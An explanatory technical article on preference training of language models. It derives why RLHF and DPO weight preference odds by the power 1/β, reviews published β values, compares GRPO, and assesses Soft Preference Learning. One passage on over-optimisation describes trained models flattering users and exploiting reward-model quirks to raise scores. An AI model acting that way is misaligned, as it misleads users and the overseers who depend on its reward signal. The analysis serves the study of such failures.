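# Exponential weighting of preferences in RLHF and DPO, and whether it explains over-optimisation

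## How models are trained on preferences, and what over-optimisation is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a later, simpler method with the same goal and the same data. Developers apply these methods to a model that has already learned to predict text, to instil qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the field's current textbook, describes RLHF as one of several stages in preparing a model for use.

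With both methods, training on preferences past some point makes the responses worse, even as the number the training is meant to increase keeps going up. Researchers call this over-optimisation and disagree about its cause.

### Responses as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and it answers by drawing one at random from that distribution. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. The probability of any one response is usually tiny (a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of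 about 1 in 10^30), so the mathematics mostly uses logarithms and ratios.

Preference training starts from a model that already answers passably. To build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system whose recipe many others followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers, many written by contractors, to about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The new policy starts out identical to π_ref, and training penalises it for moving away.

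The next step is to collect comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt with two or more responses, usually drawn from the reference model, and either picks the best one or ranks them all. A ranking can then be broken down into pairs. Labellers compare responses instead of scoring them out of ten because consistent scores are hard to give. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Comparisons are noisy too. When members of that team each chose the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A workable model of preferences therefore has to be probabilistic.

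### From comparisons to scores

The usual account is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each response a single score r, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns a score difference of zero into 50% and approaches 100% as the difference grows. The preference odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are e^d, where d is the score difference, so the difference is the logarithm of the odds. If the difference is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, the odds are 4 to 1 and A wins 80% of comparisons. Doubling the difference to 2.773 squares the odds to 16 to 1, and A wins about 94%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted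 odds unchanged, but multiplying every score by a constant changes them.

This is an approximation. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it blends annotators with different tastes into one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists both as ways real preferences depart from the model.

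RLHF obtains the scores by training a second network, the reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number per response. For each comparison, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, the training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.22 if the network gives the winner an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it gives that chance to the response the labeller rejected. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted odds match the frequencies in the data. Developers commonly make only one pass through the comparisons, because a large network soon starts to memorise them.

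### The RLHF objective

The language model then trains against these scores. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of responses drawn from the new policy. The second is a penalty for distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows large when the new policy puts much of its probability on responses that were rare under the reference model. The coefficient β multiplies the divergence, so it sets the penalty per nat.

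A case with only two possible responses, A and B, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the reference model produces each half the time, and that A scores 1.386 and B scores 0.

| Policy | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% of the time (reference) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A 80% of the time | 1.109 | 0.193 | 0.916 | 1.090 |
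| A always | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.317 |

At β = 1, always answering A scores no higher than the unchanged reference model, and the 80% policy scores higher than both. A smaller β gives preferences more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so at β = 0.1 always answering A scores highest of the three.

The penalty serves several purposes. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to preserve some randomness in the outputs and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which mattered because the labellers judged only style. Ouyang and colleagues applied it at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty remains the most popular restraint of its kind, and most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026, according to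 Lambert. Some researchers instead set a fixed budget of KL divergence, which expresses the same trade-off differently.

Text comes in discrete tokens, so developers can't directly differentiate the score with respect to the words. They use reinforcement learning instead, classically an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO draws a batch of responses from the current policy and computes each one's score minus β times the logarithm of its density ratio. It then adjusts the network to make responses that did better than expected more probable and the rest less probable, while limiting how far any single update can move the policy. It repeats this with a fresh batch from the changed policy, so the reward model keeps scoring new text, most of which no labeller has ever compared with anything.

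### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without drawing new responses during training. DPO works directly on the stored comparisons and minimises, for each pair,

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β times the logarithm of the response's density ratio. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward, because the language model now also serves as the reward model.

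Each training step pushes up the probability of the winning response and pushes down that of the losing one. The push is stronger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. The loss measures only the gap between the two responses, relative to the reference model, so both can lose probability as long as the loser loses more. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of the method in practice. The lost probability must go to other responses, which the comparison did not include. DPO is nonetheless easy to run and takes little compute, and Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 are among the widely used models trained with it.

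### What over-optimisation is

Developers want responses that serve people well, but they optimise a score from a reward model, which is a network trained on a limited number of comparisons. Most later work uses the terms from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The proxy reward is the learned score that training optimises. The gold reward is a better measure, used only to check the result. Ideally it would be careful human judgement, but in experiments it is often a larger reward model because human labels are expensive.

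Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls. When both are plotted against the KL divergence from the reference model, the curves typically start out together. The proxy curve then keeps climbing, while the gold curve climbs more slowly, peaks and falls. Training on preferences therefore works as intended up to the peak, after which further divergence raises the proxy reward but makes the model worse. This effect is usually linked to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

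*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward, although its abstract also includes a plateau. The wider definition seems safer, since we often cannot distinguish a plateau from a slow decline when measurements are noisy.

The symptoms of over-optimisation that Lambert mentions include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, flattery of the user, and, in cruder cases, repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model.

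Narrowing, which many papers call mode collapse, is a loss of variety in a model's outputs, and it is easy to confuse with over-optimisation. In the two-response case above, if the scores are right and people prefer A in 80% of comparisons, the policy that always answers A has the highest possible gold reward. It also has no variety, and never gives the response that people preferred in the other 20% of comparisons. One may object to that policy, but it is not over-optimised by this measure. If the scores wrongly favour A when people prefer B, moving from 50% to 80% A raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. The policy is then over-optimised, even though it still answers B 20% of the time and so keeps most of its variety. A real model can have both problems at once, which is one reason why discussions of the subject conflate them.

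The other is ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. To test for it, researchers hold back some comparisons and check whether the reward model predicts them. A reward model can pass that test and still be open to over-optimisation, because the held-back comparisons involve the same sort of responses as the training data, while the policy moves towards a different sort. Lambert describes overfitting as a gap between two sets of data on one metric, and over-optimisation as a gap between two metrics. Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, because a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons will have more errors for the policy to exploit.

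The definition of over-optimisation has to be adjusted for DPO, which has an implicit reward but no separate proxy for an optimiser to push upwards. DPO's inventors left open how over-optimisation would appear in it, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, concede that the notion is "not well-defined" for methods of this family. They use a strong language model such as GPT-4 as a stand-in for the gold reward, which is now common. This judge compares the trained model's responses with a fixed set of answers, and the win rate is the share of the trained model's responses that it prefers. Over-optimisation in DPO then means that the win rate rises and later falls as the policy moves further from the reference model. Because the judge only approximates human opinion, a fall in the win rate is weaker evidence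 than a fall in a true gold reward would be.

The hump in the gold curve is compatible with three explanations, which call for different remedies. The objective itself may be wrong, since the policy that exactly maximises it raises the preference odds to the power 1/β, which is large when β is small. The objective may instead be sound but the learned scores fed into it mistaken. Or training may never reach the policy that maximises the objective, and may cause the decline on the way there.

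## Why preferences enter with the exponent 1/β

For any given set of scores, exactly one policy maximises the RLHF objective, and it can be found with a few lines of calculus. This policy is the target distribution, which ideal training would reach. It is formed by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a weight that depends on the response's score. The exponent 1/β comes from that weight.

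### Deriving the target distribution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. A policy is then a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible response, and the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

with both sums running over all responses. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising some means lowering others. A Lagrange multiplier handles this constraint. We subtract λ(Σ π(y) − 1) from the objective, where λ is a constant still to be found, and look for the point at which the derivative with respect to every π(y) is zero. For each response, that condition is

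r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0

So the score minus β times the log density ratio must come to the same number for every response. If it came to more for A than for B, moving a little probability from B to A would improve the objective. Solving for π(y), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

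The objective is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL penalty. Each extra point of score adds 1/β nats to the log density ratio, which multiplies the probability by a fixed factor of e^(1/β).

Lambert reaches the same formula without a multiplier, by rearranging the objective until it contains the divergence between the policy and π*. In the notation used here, the objective becomes

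β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π*. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from π*. In the earlier two-response case, where people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, with β = 0.1, a policy that always answers A falls short by about one ten-millionth of a point.

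The target never quite becomes a policy that always gives the same answer, unless the reference model already was one. It also cannot produce a response to which the reference model gave zero probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model stays between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.01, the limit is a factor of about 10^43, which is too large to restrain the target much.

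### From scores to preference odds

The constant Z is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it for a language model. It disappears when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the preference odds. Dividing the exponent by β is the same as raising those odds to the power 1/β. Hence

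target odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent statement that uses the preference probability instead of the odds. They use it to explain why trained models' outputs become less varied.

If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the reference odds are 1 and only the preference matters. The table shows the probability of A under the target distribution in this case.

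| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

For the 80% row, the preference odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.5 they become 16 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they become 4^10 to 1, or roughly a million to one. Even a 55% majority, which could easily be an accident of who did the labelling, produces a policy that gives the majority's answer about seven times out of eight at β = 0.1.

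The name "exponential weighting" is slightly loose, because the weight is exponential in the score and in 1/β but is a power of the preference odds. Halving β therefore squares the weight. At β = 0.1, adding 0.1 to any response's score multiplies its weight by e, and doubling the odds multiplies it by 2^10 = 1,024, whatever the starting odds.

### What happens at β = 1

At β = 1 the exponent is 1, and the target is a plain product of two distributions. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) connects the formula to older work on combining expert opinions, where it is called logarithmic pooling. The two "experts" are the reference model and a distribution proportional to exp(r(y)), which describes how often people would pick each response if they could choose among all of them. The pool is a weighted geometric average, with weight 1 on the reference model and weight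 1/β on people's choices.

At β = 1, the target odds are the reference odds multiplied by the preference odds, so the target matches people's preferences only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Suppose the reference model answers B 90% of the time and people prefer A in 80% of comparisons. The target odds for A are then 1/9 × 4, so A appears 31% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor of 4 becomes 4^10, so the same reference model has little effect and A appears in more than 99.99% of answers.

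In one setting, β = 1 gives an especially natural result. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, teach a model to follow a single piece of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. They create synthetic preference data by having the model revise its ordinary response to follow the feedback, and always marking the revision as preferred. They show that such data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a score equal to the logarithm of the response's probability under the revising policy divided by its probability under the original policy. With the original model as reference, the target at β = 1 is the revising policy itself. At β = 2 it is the geometric mean of the two policies, and below 1 it is a sharpened version of the revising policy that also avoids what the original model tended to write. Suppose the original model uses an emoji in half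 of such emails and the revising policy in one in ten. If we treat emails with and without emojis as the only two responses, the target uses an emoji in one email in ten at β = 1 and in about one in 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. A user who made this request may be happy with the second figure.

### DPO has the same target

DPO contains no explicit score, but it uses the same formula backwards. Solving the target distribution for the score gives

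r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

When we subtract one response's score from another's, the terms with Z cancel again, leaving the difference between the two implicit rewards. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss.

The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference odds match the frequencies in the data, just as for a reward model. If people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, β times the gap between the two log density ratios must therefore equal ln 4, or about 1.386. At β = 0.1 the gap must be 13.86 nats, so A's density ratio must be 4^10 times B's. A small β moves the policy further from the reference model in both methods. It weakens the penalty on that movement in RLHF, whereas in DPO it reduces how much each nat of movement changes the predicted preference, so the policy has to move further to fit the same labels.

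Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, likewise find that DPO has the same target as RLHF but uses a different objective to reach it. This equivalence assumes an ideal optimum, comparisons that cover all the relevant responses, and a network that can represent the solution. Actual DPO runs may produce a different policy.

### Preferences that do not fit Bradley–Terry

Real preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model only roughly, so it is worth knowing how much of the formula depends on it. Zhang and Ranganath work with a more general score. They take the probability that a response y beats an opponent, apply some increasing function h to it, and average the result over a chosen set of opponents, for instance responses from the reference model. With a KL penalty, the target is proportional to

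π_ref(y) · exp( (1/β) · average of h(P(y beats opponent)) )

RLHF corresponds to setting h to the log-odds. If Bradley–Terry holds, the average log-odds of y equals its score minus the opponents' average score. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels and leaves the earlier formula. Even when Bradley–Terry fails, the weight is still the geometric mean of y's preference odds against the opponents, raised to the power 1/β.

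The target then depends on the choice of opponents. Suppose preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons. Against an equal mixture of the three, every response has average log-odds of zero, and the target is the reference model. If people's preferences stay the same but half of the opponents are B and a quarter each are A and C, A's average log-odds rise to 0.35, C's fall to −0.35 and B's stay at zero. At β = 0.1 the weights are then 32 for A, 1/32 for C and 1 for B, so if the reference model produces the three responses equally often, the target produces A 97% of the time.

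The function h also matters. Zhang and Ranganath's family includes the plain probability of winning, without the logarithm. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, and A is preferred to B 80% of the time. Against opponents drawn from the reference model, A then wins 65% of the time on average and B wins 35%. At β = 0.1, this difference of 0.3 makes A's weight only 20 times B's, so the target gives A a probability of 95%, instead of 99.9999% with log-odds. The exponential therefore comes from the KL penalty, and it becomes a power of the odds because preferences are expressed as log-odds.

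### The effective exponent

The exponent equals 1/β only if the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a difference of 1.386 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. Multiplying every score by c changes the exponent on people's actual preference odds to c/β.

This happens easily. An overconfident reward model might give A a lead of 2.773 over B, which predicts that people prefer A 94% of the time when they actually prefer it 80% of the time. Here c is 2, and at β = 0.1 the actual odds enter with the exponent 20. A developer who divides all scores by 2 before training brings the exponent back to 10. Two RLHF runs with the same β can therefore have quite different targets, and we can infer little about the exponent from a published β unless we know how the developers scaled the reward. DPO leaves less room for such differences because its loss fits β times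 the log density ratios directly to the comparisons.

### How far the reference model can resist

Odds of a million to one correspond to a difference of 13.9 nats in log-probability, and long responses routinely differ by more than that under the reference model. Suppose A and B are equally probable up to some point, and A then continues for 20 more tokens, each with probability one half. Those tokens make A 2^20 times less probable than B. An 80% preference for A is odds of 4 to 1, which at β = 0.1 become 4^10. Since 4^10 equals 2^20, the extra tokens exactly cancel the preference. For two 200-token responses, an average difference of only about 7% in the probability of each token is enough to do the same.

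Results from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, fit this arithmetic. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other on Llama 2, on pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked the better response higher in 72% of held-out pairs for the Mistral model and 77% for the Llama model, but the policies' own probabilities did so in only 50% and 46%. The reference models had started at about 44%, somewhat favouring the worse response, and training had mostly not reversed this. At β = 0.005, the policies' own probabilities ranked about 70% and 68% of pairs correctly, although the implicit rewards' accuracy had hardly improved. These results don't confirm the formula, because the trained networks may not have reached their targets.

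This protection is much stronger for particular wordings than for kinds of response. A polite refusal can take millions of forms, each extremely improbable. If they all have the same score, the formula multiplies their total probability by the same weight as each individual probability, but the total is rarely so small. If the reference model is polite in 1% of its answers and people prefer politeness in 80% of comparisons, then at β = 0.1 the odds of a polite answer rise from 1:99 to more than 10,000:1. For broad traits that many different responses share, such as tone, length or flattery, the reference model therefore limits change much less than a comparison of two single texts suggests.

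### Published values of β

Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1, which would mean exponents of 10 to 100. They use 0.1 in their own DPO experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, Zephyr and Tülu 2, two open models from 2023, also used 0.1. When Liu and colleagues tried other values, their Mistral model did best on an instruction-following benchmark at 0.01 and their Llama model at 0.02. Halving β from there made both worse, and at 0.005 the Llama model's output degenerated. Zhang and Ranganath used values from 0.001 to 1 in experiments across several objectives. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched between 0.01 and 0.3 for DPO, depending on the model.

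Some open recipes of 2025 and 2026 have much larger values of β because they define it differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, gives β = 5 for its 7B Think, 32B Think and 7B Instruct models. It uses a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each response's log density ratio by the response's number of tokens before multiplying by β. Without that division, β = 5 would mean an exponent of 0.2, which would shrink an 80% preference to 57%. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss, also with β = 5, to train the 7B model of the preceding OLMo 2 generation on its official preference data.

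For two responses of equal length n, dividing by length turns β into β/n, so the exponent on the preference odds is n/β. At β = 5 it is 10 for responses of 50 tokens, 100 for 500 tokens and 1,000 for 5,000 tokens. Responses of 5,000 tokens are plausible for models that reason at length before answering, since the 7B Think model trained on sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. The required change looks milder per token. To represent an 80% preference, the gap between the two responses' log density ratios must average 0.28 nats per token at any length, whereas ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 requires 0.028 nats per token for responses of 500 tokens. When the two lengths differ, the normalising constant no longer cancels and the target isn't a simple power of the odds.

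| Recipe or experiment | Method | β | Exponent on preference odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Tülu 2 | DPO | 0.1 | 10 |
| Best values in Liu and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 and 0.02 | 100 and 50 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | DPO | 0.01 to 0.3 | 3 to 100 |
| Zhang and Ranganath | RLHF and variants | 0.001 to 1 | 1 to 1,000, if the scores are calibrated |
| *Olmo 3* | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | Length in tokens divided by 5, for equal lengths |

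The Olmo 3 developers kept β fixed and varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. They report that performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, after which further tuning hurt it. So performance can peak and then decline even when β is fixed, but this result alone doesn't show whether the target or the path towards it causes the decline.

### GRPO has a different target

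Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. For each prompt, it draws a group of responses and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and penalises moving away from the reference model, with a coefficient β. Vojnovic and Yun show that, even with this penalty, GRPO has a different target from the one described earlier.

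They look for a policy that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring the algorithm's limit on the size of each update. For every response that such a policy produces,

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the expected advantage of y minus the policy's average. RLHF has an exponential in this place. The two weights are nearly equal when a(y)/β is small, since both are then close to 1 + a(y)/β, but they separate quickly for bad responses. With a value of −10, the GRPO formula leaves a response with one eleventh of its reference probability, while an exponential would leave it with 1/22,000.

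The difference comes from the penalty. GRPO's designers wanted it to estimate the usual KL divergence, and its average value is correct when the responses are sampled from the current policy. But training follows the gradient, and Vojnovic and Yun find that the penalty's gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response the reference model could produce approaches zero. They could not tell whether the designers intended this.

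Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the reward differences. Suppose again that two responses have equal reference probabilities, that the reward model scores A above B, and that β = 0.1. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, the policy answers A 95.2% of the time with groups of two, and 99.8% in the limit of very large groups. Because only the order of the scores matters, these figures are the same whether A's lead corresponds to a 55% preference or an 80% one. RLHF would give 88% for the 55% preference and 99.9999% for the 80% one. GRPO can therefore give a response that loses narrowly less probability than RLHF would, and a response that loses badly more.

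With more than two responses, the size of the reward differences matters again, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards still makes the penalty vary in strength. In large groups, the effective penalty coefficient is β times that standard deviation. As the policy concentrates on a few similar responses, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

GRPO's rewards often come from a rule that checks whether an answer is correct, in which case there are no preference odds to raise to a power. When they come from a reward model trained on preferences, two changes to the algorithm would bring back the RLHF target. Reweighting the penalty so that its gradient is that of the usual KL divergence would restore the exponential. Removing the division by the standard deviation would restore the scores, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of G responses.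 With both changes and groups of eight, the exponent on the preference odds would be 0.875/β.

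## The view that the target is too narrow even when preferences are learned correctly

Even if a reward model predicted every comparison perfectly, RLHF would still target a policy with very little variety. Slocum and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the objective and attribute it to the KL penalty, in which a single coefficient controls two things that developers may want to set separately.

### One coefficient for two jobs

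The KL divergence from the reference model is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y) over its own responses, and it measures how varied those responses are. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and ln 4, or 1.386 nats, for one that chooses evenly among four. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the new policy's responses, which is high when the policy writes text that was improbable under the reference model. The RLHF objective therefore adds β for each nat of entropy and subtracts β for each nat of cross-entropy. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further from the reference model also reduces the bonus for variety.

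Slocum and colleagues illustrate the result with a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In their imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They suggest that a model's answers would ideally reflect this spread. Suppose that each option's score is the logarithm of its share, so that the shares act as Bradley–Terry strengths, and that the reference model picks all four options equally often. Under the RLHF target, each option's probability is then proportional to its share raised to the power 1/β.

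| β | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in the same way but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the target gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. But at β = 0.1 the least popular option in the survey has a probability of only about 1 in 25 million, so users who want to hear that opinion would almost never see it.

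The effect is weaker when people have only a slight preference. Slocum and colleagues say that if someone has no strong preference between two synonyms, the target will still use one of them nearly all the time. This is true of a 51% preference at β = 0.01, but it is an overstatement at β = 0.1, where the target uses the preferred synonym only 60% of the time.

Some trained models do show extreme narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts where every option should be equally likely, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts the gap in log-probability exceeded 14 nats, about what an 80% preference produces at β = 0.1. This match is weak evidence that exponential weighting causes the narrowing, because the paper attributes the problem to instruction-targeted post-training in general,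 which usually includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training. Narrowing is also not universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and dataset produce outputs that are too varied.

### Soft Preference Learning

The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the two parts of the penalty separate coefficients. The objective becomes

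E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

where α sets the reward for variety and β sets the pull towards the reference model. Setting α = β brings back RLHF. The same calculus as before gives the new target:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

For two responses, this means

target odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α)

The exponent on preferences now depends only on α. In the earlier example, the reference model answers B 90% of the time, while people prefer A in 80% of comparisons. Under RLHF, A appears in 31% of answers at β = 1 and in more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference odds of 1/9 become a factor of 0.80, the preference odds stay at 4, and A appears 76% of the time. This is slightly below the 80% in the data because the reference model still has some influence.

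SPL also has a version that needs no reinforcement learning. It minimises, over the stored comparisons,

−log σ( α log [π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − β log [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] )

which is the DPO loss when α = β.

The new target is the DPO target with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β a global temperature. Ordinary temperature, a setting users can change when sampling a response, applies the same operation to one token at a time. Values above 1 make each token more random, and over a long text the unlikely choices accumulate until the output becomes incoherent. A global temperature above 1 flattens the distribution over whole responses without changing their ranking. At β = 0.1, matching people's preferences requires α = 1, which gives a global temperature of 10.

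### How well it works

In their main test, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, holding β at 0.1 and varying the global temperature from 1 to 11. They compared these models with an ordinary DPO model sampled at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and with several rules for cutting off improbable tokens. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. Across the nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine and beat every sampling rule in six. SPL's quality also fell as the temperature rose, but its output never became mostly nonsense.

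They then looked at problems where variety is useful. If a program can check answers, a model can attempt a hard mathematics problem many times and needs to succeed only once. In their example, 60% of preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. At β = 0.1 the target uses coordinates in under 2% of attempts, and at β = 0.01 practically never. For this experiment they trained a different Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a larger preference dataset. They chose β = 0.1 over 0.01 because it substantially improved problem-solving. They took 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and from MATH, a harder set. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct.

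| Problems | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

More variety improved results on the hard problems but worsened them on the medium ones. It also made the model much less accurate when it had only one try. On easy GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 34% with DPO to 24% with SPL at 1.1. With so few problems, gaps of a few percentage points could be due to chance. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less probable than the most likely one, to each method, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems.

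These results are better evidence for making the policy more varied than for the explanation in terms of majorities. At a global temperature of 1.1, the exponent on the preference odds falls only from 10 to 9.1, which moves a 60% preference from 98.3% to 97.6% in the target, so minority preferences gain almost nothing. But the same setting raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.91, so two solutions that differed by 50 nats under the reference model now differ by about 45. For long texts that is a large change, and the gains on hard problems probably come more from it than from a fairer weighting of preferences.

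The third experiment tested calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Slocum and colleagues had models answer two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, and compared the probability on each answer letter with actual accuracy. DPO made calibration worse. Raising the global temperature improved it, and soon made it better than before preference training, without loss of accuracy. This fits the theory more directly, since the overconfidence predicted from a high exponent is visible in a single token, where the reference model can do little to offset it. In a smaller test on 60 political statements, SPL at a global temperature of 2 gave about as wide a range of opinions as DPO at a token temperature of 1.4, and stayed coherent where DPO did not.

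### Preference collapse and matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues made a similar case a little earlier in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy practically ignores minority preferences, and they stress that it can happen even with an oracle reward model, which represents human preferences perfectly. Better data or a larger reward model would then not fix the problem. In their view, stopping training early would not fully fix it either, because it only stops the policy partway to a biased target.

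They put more of the blame on the reference model. It has not yet been aligned with human preferences, so the KL penalty passes its biases on to the policy. No single β can correct this on every prompt. When the reference model answers B 90% of the time, some β between 0.1 and 1 gives A exactly its 80% share, but a prompt with different reference odds would need a different β.

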